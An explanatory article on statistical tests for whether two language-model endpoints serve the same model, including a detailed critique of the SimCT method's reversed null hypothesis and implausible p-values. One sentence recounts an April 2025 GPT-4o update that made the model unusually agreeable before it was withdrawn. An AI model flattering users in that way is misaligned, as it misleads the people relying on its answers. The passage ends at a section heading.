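# Statistical Tests for Whether Two Language Models Are the Same

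## What does it mean for two language models to be the same?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine its behaviour. Most people use a model through an API, which takes a prompt (the input text) and returns an answer. Someone with access to two such APIs often needs to know whether both serve the same model. They could compare the weights directly if they had them, but with API access alone they see only the answers, which vary by chance even when the model hasn't changed. Statistical tests of model sameness use samples of answers to try to determine whether two models differ by more than this chance variation.

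What such a test can establish depends on what "same" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends.

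Temperature enters through the softmax. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A high T shrinks the gaps between logits and so evens out the probabilities; a low T widens them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four possible next tokens, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

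| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, two independent runs of this model pick the same token about 47% of the time, which is the sum of the squares of the four probabilities. At temperature 0.5, they agree about 76% of the time. The model computes each new set of probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

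As T falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the most probable token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding. This removes chance in theory, but Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that answers can still vary, because rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software and the batch in which a request runs. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs", and that Opus models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default. Customers testing those models therefore can't lower the temperature to reduce random variation.

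The probability of a whole answer is the product of the token probabilities along it. A model's output distribution, at given settings, is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible answer to a prompt. Nobody can write this distribution out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of just 20 tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's calculation. An outsider can only draw samples from the distribution.

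Software applies temperature token by token, so raising it can make whole answers less varied, as an example in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows. This can happen when the first token determines how varied the rest of the answer can be. If the most likely first token leads to many different continuations and an unlikely one leads to a single stock phrase, a higher temperature makes the stock phrase more likely.

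### Four senses of "same"

With that machinery in place, the claim that models A and B are the same could mean any of the following.

1. Same weights: the two files contain identical numbers.
2. Same output distribution: at given settings, every possible answer to every prompt has the same probability under A and under B.
3. Same score distribution: a response score, meaning a number that someone computes from an answer or a pair of answers, takes each value with the same probability for both models.
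4. Same mean score: the response scores have the same average over the queries.

Each sense implies the one below it, but equal weights give equal output distributions only if everything else about the two systems is also equal. In the table above, the logits are the same throughout, yet the chance of looking up the order ranges from 45% to 87% depending on the temperature. Temperature is only one of many settings. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a public model name as leading to a whole configuration, which typically includes the weights, hidden instructions (the system prompt), document retrieval, misuse filters, hardware and serving software. Changing the system prompt changes the answers even when the weights stay the same.

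The lower steps assume only that the tester scores both models in the same way. A score is a function of the answers, so if the two models have the same distribution over answers, their scores also have the same distribution and therefore the same mean.

The converse of each of these implications is false. Renumbering the units inside one layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the file but not the output distribution (rounding aside). A more serious problem is that models with different answer distributions can have the same score distribution. Many tests score how similar two answers to the same query are, and they need a reference pair, with both answers from the same model, to show how much that model varies by chance. Suppose A answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, B always answers "yes", and the score is 1 when two answers match and 0 when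 they don't. Two answers from A match half the time, and so do an answer from A and an answer from B. The two score distributions are therefore identical even though the models are different.

Comparing mean scores discards even more information. One model might score 0.6 on every answer, while another scores 1.0 on half its answers and 0.2 on the rest. Both average 0.6, but a user would quickly notice the difference.

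Researchers use stricter and looser definitions of sameness. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count two models as the same if their output distributions are equal on the prompts the user cares about, under the same decoding settings. They argue that the usual checks do not establish this, because greedy decoding compares only the most probable token at each step, although users mostly sample, and two models with different distributions can have equal accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) likewise defines model substitution as a departure from the advertised model's output distribution. Kübler and colleagues test a weaker condition, with the null hypothesis that a compressed or accelerated model has the same average accuracy as the original. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *SimCT*, call two models consistent when their output distributions are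 the same for all queries, but test for this by comparing mean scores.

Other papers define sameness more loosely. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's identity as its family and size, so a copy running at lower numerical precision keeps its identity. An honest provider may choose its own temperature, repetition penalties or default system prompt, so the audit in *API-TAIL* (2026) tests a composite null hypothesis, which covers a range of acceptable versions of the claimed model.

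The answers from two models can only provide evidence about whether the models have the same output distribution. If two models have different weights but are equally likely to give any particular answer to any prompt, no number of queries will distinguish them.

### Who needs to know

The question arises when one team develops a model and another deploys it. In the industrial setting that Zhao and colleagues describe, the deployment team may use different chips, different serving software or an incorrect temperature setting. It wants evidence that none of this has shifted the output distribution, without exchanging model files and a week of messages.

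A customer who pays for a named model is in a weaker position, because they see only text and the provider may save money by serving a compressed or smaller model. A careless test can lead the customer to accuse an honest provider or trust a dishonest one, and both mistakes are serious.

Evaluators worry about whether a published test result still applies. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that the model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one described in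 the safety documents. DeepSeek, for instance, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, while the model behind that name has gone through several versions.

Providers' own labels are not enough to establish that a model has stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the fingerprint field that OpenAI attaches to its answers, across six model names and two months, and found no endpoint stable enough to rely on, even among dated snapshots. The evaluator also needs more than matching weights, because the prompt, the numerical path or the scoring can change a reported result while the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) stays fixed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore recommends recording all of these along with the exact model revision.

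### The statistical terms, with one example

Suppose a team sends 100 queries to an original model and to a deployed copy, and an automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1. The original scores 0.02 higher on average, and the standard deviation of the per-query differences is 0.10. The copy may be slightly worse, or the gap may be due to chance.

The null hypothesis is the statement that a test assumes true and looks for evidence against. Here it is that the true mean difference is zero, which is sameness in the weakest of the four senses. A paired t-test measures how far the observed mean lies from zero, relative to the spread of the differences:

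t = d̄ / (s / √N)

where d̄ is the mean difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and N the number of queries. The team gets 0.02 / (0.10 / 10) = 2.0.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For t = 2.0 with 100 queries, it is about 0.048, counting departures in either direction. The team compares the p-value with a significance level, a cut-off it should have fixed beforehand. Most people use 0.05, although, as Kübler and colleagues remark, that figure has no deeper meaning. Since 0.048 is below 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

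A test's result might be wrong. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm (type I error), and a valid test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no difference. Failing to reject when a difference is real is a miss (type II error). Power is the probability that the test rejects when a given difference is real, or one minus the probability of a miss. Effect size is how large the difference is, which in the example is 0.02 points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

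The same effect size is stronger evidence of a difference when N is larger. In the table, N varies while the observed mean difference stays at 0.02 and the standard deviation at 0.10. The last column gives the power of the test if those are also the true values.

| Queries | t | p-value | Power at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.048 | 51% |
| 400 | 4.0 | below 0.0001 | 98% |

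The copy is no worse in the bottom row than in the top one. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), makes the general point that even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value with enough data, and a large effect can fail to produce one when there is little data.

The test uses per-query differences because both models answer the same queries. A query's difficulty shifts both models' scores in the same direction, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two models that each answer about half of a benchmark correctly and disagree on about a tenth of the questions. Treating the two accuracies as independent would overstate the uncertainty of their difference by a factor of about 2.2, and real losses of quality would be mistaken for noise.

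A p-value is often misread as the probability that the models are the same. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so its result cannot also be the probability of that hypothesis. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* calls this mistake the "inverse fallacy".

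Suppose a team checks 1,000 copies with 25 queries each, and 900 of them have no mean difference from the original while 100 are worse by 0.02. About 855 of the 900 pass (p above 0.05), and so do about 84 of the 100, because the test's power is only 16%. Of the copies that pass, 91% have no mean difference. If half of the 1,000 are worse instead, about 475 copies with no difference and 420 worse ones pass, and the figure drops to 53%. The test and the cut-off are the same in both cases, so the drop comes from the share of copies that were worse to begin with, which a p-value does not measure.

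A large p-value is weak evidence that two models are the same, especially when the test uses few queries. A small p-value doesn't necessarily mean the models differ, because the calculation depends on all of the test's assumptions as well as the null hypothesis. If the grader changed between the two runs, for example, the p-value could be tiny even if both runs used the same model.

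## How does the model-wise consistency test decide?

SimCT, which a team at the Chinese AI company SenseTime published in July 2024, has two parts. The response-wise test takes two answers to one query and scores how likely they are to come from the same model. The model-wise test collects these scores over many queries to decide whether the two models are the same.

### Three answers per query

To compare model A with model B, SimCT works as follows.

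1. Send a query to A twice and to B once.
2. Make two pairs from the three answers: the reference pair (both answers from A) and the test pair (one answer from A and the one from B).
3. Give each pair a response score between 0 and 1, using the same classifier for both.
4. Repeat this for every query, which produces a column of A–A scores and a column of A–B scores.
5. Run a paired t-test on the two columns.

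The classifier is LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The team limited each tree to two yes-or-no checks in a row. For example, a tree might check whether the question has fixed options, and then whether the two answers share most of their words.

The team trained the classifier on 13,781 labelled pairs of answers. For consistent pairs, it gave one model the same query twice. For inconsistent pairs, it used either two different models or one model at two different temperatures. The response score therefore estimates the probability that two answers came from the same model at the same settings. The classifier relies mostly on similarity between the answers, but the score doesn't measure similarity directly.

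### What the classifier looks at

LightGBM never sees the text of the answers. It receives a handful of numbers about each pair:

- BLEU is the share of one answer's words and short phrases that also occur in the other, with a penalty for being too short.
- ROUGE also counts shared words and phrases, but puts more weight on how much of the other answer the first one covers.
- METEOR lines up the two answers word by word and gives credit for partial matches.
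- Embedding similarity compares two lists of numbers, one per answer, in which a neural network has encoded the meaning.
- Question type records what kind of question the models were answering.

The first three come from research on machine translation and summarisation, where people use them to compare a machine's text with a human's. They overlap a good deal but fail in different cases. *YESciEval* (2025) explains that BLEU can drop to zero when two texts share only short phrases, a problem METEOR avoids.

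SimCT gives three scored examples, with the scores multiplied by 100. The third column below is a word-overlap score (ROUGE-1 F1) calculated from the English wording of the answers.

| Question | The two answers | Word overlap | SimCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a certain fish eats | "Coral." / "The three banded flag snapper feeds mainly on coral polyps." | 18 | 56.76 |
| Choose "positive" or "negative" | "Positive" / "Positive" | 100 | 88.54 |
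| The largest known organism | "The largest known organism is the blue whale." / "The currently known tallest plant is the African cotton tree." | 44 | 21.31 |

The two answers about the fish agree but share only one word. The answers about the largest organism contradict each other but share four words, "known" and three function words such as "the" and "is". SimCT's classifier correctly rates the fish answers as more consistent, while word overlap alone would reverse the ranking.

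*Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trial with 60 pairs of short software requirements. BLEU averaged 65 for paraphrases that changed about half the words and 56 for pairs with different meanings. ROUGE averaged 55 and 50, respectively. These small gaps are another good reason to add embedding similarity.

A score of 88.54 for two identical answers is reasonable because different models will often choose the same option when there are only two. *Consistency Matters* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the team's earlier paper on the problem, compares this to two different students giving identical answers on a multiple-choice test because both answered correctly. The classifier can use question type to treat a match on a closed question as weaker evidence than a match on an open one.

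### Why the test needs a reference pair

Suppose the A–B scores average 0.61. That number means little until someone knows what A scores against itself.

The *ConSCompF* paper (Karev and Xu, 2025), which presents a separate method for measuring how similar two models are, shows how much one model's answers can vary. Karev and Xu gave 5,200 instructions to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and collected five answers to each at temperature 0.7. Two answers to the same instruction had an average embedding similarity of 0.74, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Averaging the five answers into one vector removes some of the chance variation, but the averages from two runs of the same model still had a similarity of only 0.923. A copy of the model stored in 8-bit numbers also scored 0.923 against the original. Without the comparison between runs, a tester might have blamed the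 compression for a difference that also appears between two runs of the original model.

The variation also depends on the question. A request to name an animal that can fly gets much the same answer every time, while a request for a short story doesn't. Karev and Xu deal with this by giving less weight to instructions that produce varied answers. If the two models' averaged answers have similarity y, and answers from the same model to that instruction have average similarity c, the instruction contributes

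y × c + (1 − c)

to the final average. With y = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the contribution is 0.8, so a low similarity on a creative task does less to pull the total down.

SimCT instead gives each query its own reference pair. If a query produces varied answers, its A–A and A–B scores will both tend to be low, and the test uses only the gap between them. But the reference pair reflects only A's variation, and SimCT can't measure B's because B answers each query only once.

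### A worked example with five queries

Here are made-up scores for five queries.

| Query | A–A score | A–B score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |

The standard deviation of the differences is 0.0652. Dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 0.0292, so

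t = −0.09 / 0.0292 ≈ −3.09

The test compares this value with a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the five differences, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.037. Under the usual hypotheses, this is evidence that B's answers resemble A's less than A's resemble each other, but SimCT reversed the hypotheses and called two models consistent when p was 0.05 or less.

The result here depends mostly on pairing the scores by query, which removes the differences between queries. An unpaired t-test on the same ten numbers would give t ≈ −0.84 and p ≈ 0.42.

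The evidence is also stronger when the gaps are similar across queries, not just large. Query 3 has the biggest gap, yet removing it strengthens the evidence. The mean difference shrinks to −0.0625, but the remaining four differences are so similar that t becomes −5.0 and p falls to about 0.015.

### The February 2024 version

Zhao and colleagues' earlier paper already used a LightGBM classifier, but no t-test. The classifier's inputs were ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR scores and a feature for the question. The team wrote 150 questions and kept 138. The paper defined consistency as a model's internal parameters and capabilities staying unchanged through development and deployment. This is closer to "same weights" than SimCT's later definition, which is based on output distributions.

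To get from scores to a verdict, the team used two thresholds, one for answers and one for models. The SimCT paper describes the rule in this form:

share = (number of queries with an A–B score of at least λ) / N

where λ is a cut-off that the team tuned separately for each scoring method, and N is the number of queries. The models count as consistent if the share is more than half.

This rule has no reference pair, so its verdict depends on choosing the right λ. In the worked example, three of the five A–B scores pass the cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict is "consistent". If the classifier scored every pair 0.2 lower, only two A–B scores would pass and the verdict would change. The t-test result would stay the same, because the A–A scores would also drop by 0.2.

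Biased scorers are a real problem, as the February results make plain. The team asked GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers came from the same model, and Zhao and colleagues report its accuracy score separately for consistent and inconsistent cases:

| Scorer | Consistent cases | Inconsistent cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 23.75 | 94.62 | 54.48 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 80.62 | 39.23 | 55.57 |
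| Human raters | 61.88 | 57.69 | 61.72 |
| LightGBM | 81.88 | 77.72 | 79.31 |

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "different" for nearly everything. With two examples, it favored "same" instead, but its overall score hardly changed. When allowed to answer that it couldn't tell, it did so for nearly half the questions, and its accuracy on the rest came close to LightGBM's.

The question feature raised LightGBM's overall score from 72.41 to 79.31. The score rose from 71.25 to 81.88 on consistent cases but fell slightly on inconsistent cases, from 79.23 to 77.72.

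### How accurate was SimCT?

For the July paper, the team tested SimCT on 29 pairs of models, 14 consistent and 15 inconsistent, with 138 queries for each pair. The team also tried GPT-4o in place of LightGBM as the scorer. They prompted GPT-4o to give a number between 0 and 1, considering meaning, narrative logic, quality and confidence, and then applied the same t-test to those scores.

The paper reports accuracies to two decimal places, which is more precision than 29 cases support. The table shows them as counts, each with a 95% confidence interval from Wilson's formula for proportions. About 95% of intervals calculated this way in repeated studies would contain the true accuracy.

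| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 29 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCT | 93.10% | 27 | 78% to 98% |
| GPT-4o with the t-test | 86.21% | 25 | 69% to 95% |
| SimCT without question type | 82.76% | 24 | 65% to 92% |
| SimCT with a threshold vote | 79.31% | 23 | 62% to 90% |
| Human raters | 62.07% | 18 | 44% to 77% |

SimCT made two mistakes on the 29 model pairs and GPT-4o made four. Because both methods judged the same pairs, the comparison depends only on the pairs where one was right and the other wrong. If GPT-4o also got SimCT's two wrong, they disagreed on two pairs, and SimCT was right on both. Two equally good methods that disagreed twice would split 2–0 one way or the other half the time, so p = 0.5. If none of the mistakes overlapped, they disagreed on six pairs, SimCT was right on four of the six, and p is about 0.69. Either way, the result gives almost no reason to think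 that the trained classifier is better than GPT-4o, which had no training for the task.

Replacing the threshold vote with the t-test gained four pairs, and the same calculation gives a p-value between 0.125 and 0.29, depending on how the mistakes overlapped. Adding question type gained three, with p between 0.25 and 0.45. Both gains are plausible, given the bias problem described above and the similar effect of the question feature in February, but 29 pairs are too few to confirm them. The evidence that SimCT beats the human raters is much stronger, with a gap of nine pairs and a p-value of at most about 0.02. The raters, who got 18 pairs right, also did poorly in absolute terms. Calling every pair inconsistent would have got 15 right, and tossing a coin would get 18 or more about 13% of the time.

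These figures wrongly treat the 29 pairs as independent. The team drew them from ten models: Ziya, three versions of SenseTime's own SenseChat, two Baichuan models, Qwen, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and two Chinese adaptations of Llama 2. Since 14 of the pairs were consistent, at least one model must have supplied more than one consistent pair. A model with unusually repetitive answers, for example, can make a method right or wrong on several pairs at once, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Using 138 queries per pair doesn't fix this, because more queries make the verdict on each pair steadier but don't add models.

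The classifier was trained on answers from four models, Ziya and the three SenseChats, and all four are also among the ten in the test. So SimCT's accuracy could be lower than 93% on models the classifier wasn't trained on.

The threshold vote's 79.31% in the July paper is identical to LightGBM's overall score in the February paper. The July threshold results also repeat the February scores for human raters (61.72%) and for RoFormer, a neural text classifier (63.45%). If the team carried these numbers over, the improvement from 79.31% to 93.10% may not be due to the t-test alone, because the July classifier also used embedding similarity.

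### What came after

SimCT seems to have no published replication or critique. Karev and Xu don't cite it, although they work on nearly the same problem. *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services* (Miao and Fang, 2025) uses "consistency" in much the same sense, but its review of related work doesn't include SimCT.

Most later auditors have compared the answers directly instead of averaging a similarity score. *DiFR* (2025) describes two such tests: Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, and a test that ranks one answer from the API among many, typically 100, from a local copy of the claimed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which deals with resellers of model access, uses the null hypothesis that the two endpoints have the same response distribution for every request in the set.

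SimCT and Model Equality Testing use similar numbers of answers. SimCT needs three answers to each of 138 queries, or 414 in all. *KBF* (2026) includes a run of Model Equality Testing with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each side, or 500 in all. It counts an endpoint as consistent when the test fails to reject sameness at the 0.05 level.

A user who has the claimed model's weights doesn't need a second sampled answer. In Miao and Fang's test, the user runs the claimed model once over the text the provider returned, which is much faster than generating it. In the basic version, the provider is supposed to use greedy decoding, so any token that the user's copy doesn't rank first is unexpected. The user converts the gap between each token's logit and the highest logit into a confidence between 0 and 1, multiplies these confidences over stretches of ten tokens, and keeps the lowest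 product in the answer.

The baseline for this test is rounding error, which is far smaller than the chance variation between two samples that SimCT uses as its baseline. Miao and Fang ran three models of 66 to 72 billion parameters on one type of GPU and checked the answers on another. Nearly all the answers scored above 0.9.

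## What should the p-value be when the two models are identical?

If two endpoints serve the same model at the same settings, a sound test of sameness is about equally likely to return any p-value from 0 to 1. For example, a value between 0.10 and 0.15 is as likely as one between 0.90 and 0.95. Identical models therefore don't usually give p-values close to 1, although people often expect them to. SimCT's published results show p-values very close to 0 for identical models, a pattern the test can't produce as the paper describes it.

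### Why the values spread evenly

Suppose A and B are the same model. For each query the tester holds three answers: A's first, A's second and B's. All three are independent draws from one output distribution, so only the labels distinguish A's second answer from B's. Swapping those two answers turns the A–A score into the A–B score and the other way round, which reverses the sign of the difference between them. A difference of −0.10 is therefore exactly as likely as one of +0.10. This holds for every query and for any classifier, even a bad one. (A's first answer does have to sit in the same position in both pairs, because some of the classifier's inputs, such as BLEU, can change when two answers trade places.)

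When the two models are identical, each paired difference is symmetric about zero. With 138 queries, the t statistic then approximately follows the t-distribution, even if the individual differences aren't normally distributed. The p-value measures how far out in that distribution the observed t lies. Under the null hypothesis, it is 0.05 or less 5% of the time, 0.10 or less 10% of the time, and so on up to 1, so the p-value is uniformly distributed.

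When the two models are identical, the p-value is as likely to fall below 0.05 with 10,000 queries as with 100. A team that monitors an endpoint should therefore expect some false alarms. If it tests an unchanged model once a day, with fresh answers each time, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 within 20 days.

The t-test's p-value is only approximately uniform, and the approximation is worst when the model's answers hardly vary. At a very low temperature, most of the differences may be exactly zero. If all of them are, t is zero divided by zero, so the p-value is undefined.

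Uniformity also depends on the null hypothesis being a single, definite claim. Take a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that a copy scores no lower than the original. This null is true whether the copy is equal to the original or better, but the p-values are uniform only if the two are exactly equal. If the copy is better, they cluster near 1. The blog post *4 different meanings of p-value (and how my thinking has changed)* (2023) notes that a p-value computed in the usual way need not be uniform under a composite null, which is one that covers more than one possibility. An auditor who accepts several versions of a model can still require a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but shouldn't expect uniform p-values.

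### The sign-flip test

The symmetry also gives a test that doesn't need the t-distribution. If A and B are the same model, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The tester can therefore repeatedly flip the signs at random, recompute the mean, and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

The five invented queries from the previous section had differences of −0.10, −0.05, −0.20, −0.05 and −0.05. Five signs can be arranged in 32 ways. Since all five differences are negative, only the all-negative and all-positive arrangements give a mean as far from zero as −0.09, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The t-test gave 0.037 on the same data because it assumes the differences come from a normal distribution. With five queries, the sign-flip test's p-value can't go below 0.0625, so the test can never reject at the 0.05 level. With six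 queries, the minimum is 0.031.

For 138 queries there are about 3.5 × 10^41 arrangements, so the software draws a random sample of them, say L = 999, and computes

p = (1 + number of flipped means at least as far from zero as the observed mean) / (1 + L)

The two added 1s count the observed arrangement itself, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that without them, the p-value could be exactly 0 even when the null hypothesis is true, and the guarantee on false alarms would fail.

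In this version, the p-value is uniform under the null hypothesis, apart from ties, because the observed mean is one of 1,000 means that all arose in the same way. Its rank by distance from zero is therefore equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. Ties can only raise the p-value. The same reasoning underlies permutation tests, which shuffle labels instead of signs. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) states that when the two distributions are equal, the chance that p is at most α is at most α, for any statistic and any underlying distribution.

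The guarantee doesn't extend to models that merely have equal mean scores. Suppose B is a different model, and the per-query difference is +0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1, so the true mean difference is zero. With six queries, all six differences are positive 53% of the time, and the sign-flip test then gives a p-value of 0.031 and rejects. These rejections are false alarms if the test is meant to detect a difference in means, but correct if it is meant to detect any difference between the models. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) gives the same warning about comparing two groups, where for some statistics the problem persists however large the sample. For sign flips, the problem shrinks as queries are added, and at 138 queries it would usually be minor.

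Researchers don't always distinguish these two null hypotheses when they design evaluation methods. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, a paper on comparing two systems against human-labelled data, argues that earlier work wrongly tested for equal probabilities when the standard null hypothesis is that both systems' responses come from the same distribution. The same-distribution hypothesis is the right one for testing whether two models are identical.

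A tester who can query the reference model A freely can also simulate the case where the two models are identical. Gao and colleagues draw both sets of answers from A, compute their statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times to estimate its distribution. They also offer a version that shuffles the answers, for users who can't collect the extra ones, though it may have less power.

### Comparing a model with itself

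Before relying on any of these tests, a team should use it many times to compare a model with itself. Each run sends the queries to the model three times and treats one set of answers as if it came from a second model. After 200 runs, about 10 p-values should be below 0.05, and anything from 4 to 16 is normal. The rest should be spread evenly, so a histogram with a peak at either end means something is wrong with the test. At SimCT's size of 414 answers per run, the check takes 82,800 answers, which is practical when the answers are short.

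In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) ran several checks of this kind for a related problem, deciding which of two language models is more accurate. They tested up to 15 open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with 2,365 questions in each. They gave every model each question in 16 prompt layouts, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options, once without worked examples and once with two. For each benchmark, their method is designed to keep the chance of even one false claim about any pair of models at 5%.

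In one check, the models' names were shuffled at random within each question, so that no model was better than another. The method made at least one false claim in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffles, depending on the benchmark. With 200 shuffles per benchmark, the standard error is 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so these rates are compatible with 5%.

They also randomly flipped the signs of one pair's per-question gaps, much as described above. On the science benchmark ARC-Easy, this produced a false overall winner only twice in 21,000 trials. The rate is low because a winner has to lead both with and without worked examples, and by a large enough margin to account for the 210 comparisons on that benchmark.

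The third check was a real self-comparison, and the results were worse. Li and Ni split the 16 prompt layouts into two halves and compared each model's answers on one half with its own answers on the other. On ARC-Easy, the model came out better than itself in 157 of 3,000 splits, or 5.2%. Over all four benchmarks the figure was 3.6%, compared with 18.7% for a simpler method that averaged the results with and without examples. The two halves used the same model and questions and differed only in the wording and the order of the options. Adding more questions would not remove errors caused by those differences.

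Li and Ni designed this stress test to fall outside their method's guarantee, so the result doesn't count against the method. It shows why flipping signs can't replace actually comparing a model with itself. Random flips impose the symmetry on the data, so they can only check the arithmetic. If the tester collected A's answers on Monday with one system prompt and B's on Tuesday with another, the flipped data will still look balanced. Only running the same model through the whole procedure can expose the fault. For the same reason, it is sensible to send the three requests for each query close together and in random order.

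### SimCT's reversed null hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues reverse the usual null hypothesis. Theirs is that the mean A–B score is "not equal" to the mean A–A score, and they call two models consistent when p is 0.05 or less. Their motive is reasonable, since a large p-value in an ordinary test is only weak evidence that a copy is faithful.

"Not equal" can't be the null hypothesis in a t-test. Computing a p-value requires knowing how the data would behave if the null hypothesis were true, and "not equal" covers every possible difference, including one of a millionth of a point. If two models differ by that little, a valid test may wrongly declare them the same at most 5% of the time. Such a small difference is practically undetectable with 138 queries, so any valid test will also declare identical models the same at most about 5% of the time. Equivalence tests, which a later section explains,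 avoid this problem because the tester specifies in advance how large a difference would matter.

According to a footnote in the paper, a SimCT p-value of at least 0.95 is equivalent to rejecting equal means with a p-value of at most 0.05. This suggests that the team may instead have reported 1 minus the ordinary p-value. Since the ordinary p-value is uniform for identical models, so is 1 minus it, and the expected verdicts on 1,000 identical pairs are as follows.

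| Ordinary p-value | 1 minus p | Expected number of pairs | Verdict under SimCT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Below 0.05 | 50 | Consistent |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 900 | Inconsistent |
| Below 0.05 | Above 0.95 | 50 | Inconsistent |

Under this reading, identical models would fail 95% of the time. To pass, their two means would have to agree to within about 6% of a standard error. If the per-query differences had a standard deviation of 0.10, the means could differ by at most about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding queries would shrink this margin and the chance variation at the same rate, so the pass rate would stay at 5%.

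SimCT's reported accuracy shows that the team did not use the rule in the table. The test classified 27 of 29 pairs correctly, so at least 12 of the 14 consistent pairs must have passed. If each had a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the probability of 12 or more passes would be about 2 in 100 trillion. The rule in the table would score at best about 54%, nearly all of it from the 15 inconsistent pairs.

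### The Baichuan p-values

The paper lists p-values for one small group of models, two from the Chinese company Baichuan with about 7 and 13 billion weights. The team ran the larger model at two temperatures. The table's rows show model A, which supplies the reference pair, and its columns show model B.

| | 13B, temperature 0.2 | 7B, temperature 0.2 | 13B, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **13B, temperature 0.2** | 4.87 × 10^−17 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
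| **7B, temperature 0.2** | 0.99 | 3.58 × 10^−10 | 0.99 |
| **13B, temperature 0.5** | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The two halves of the table needn't match exactly, because swapping A and B changes which model supplies the reference pair. This is why the change of temperature gives 0.79 in one direction and 0.82 in the other.

Reporting 1 minus p could explain the values off the diagonal, but not those on it. Off the diagonal, 0.99 would be a p-value of 0.01, good evidence that the 7B and 13B models differ, and 0.79 would be an inconclusive 0.21. On the diagonal, three comparisons of a model with itself should give values scattered between 0 and 1, and the chance that all three are 0.02 or less is 8 in a million. A value as small as the middle one, 3.58 × 10^−10, should occur about once in 2.8 billion comparisons.

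The smallest value has a second problem, which comes from how computers store numbers. Statistical software normally uses double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, so neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10^−16 apart. If a program computes p and subtracts it from 1, the answer is either exactly 0 or at least 1.1 × 10^−16, so it can't be 4.87 × 10^−17. A program could compute the small probability directly. Even then, a value of 3.58 × 10^−10 would require the two mean scores to agree to within less than a billionth of a standard error, which doesn't happen when a model answers 138 questions at random.

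If the printed numbers were ordinary p-values, the test would have found overwhelming evidence that Baichuan-13B differs from itself and no sign of a difference between the 13B and 7B models.

### What could have produced them

The pattern looks like the output of an equivalence-type test with a margin that the paper doesn't mention. This is an inference from the numbers, and nothing in the text confirms it.

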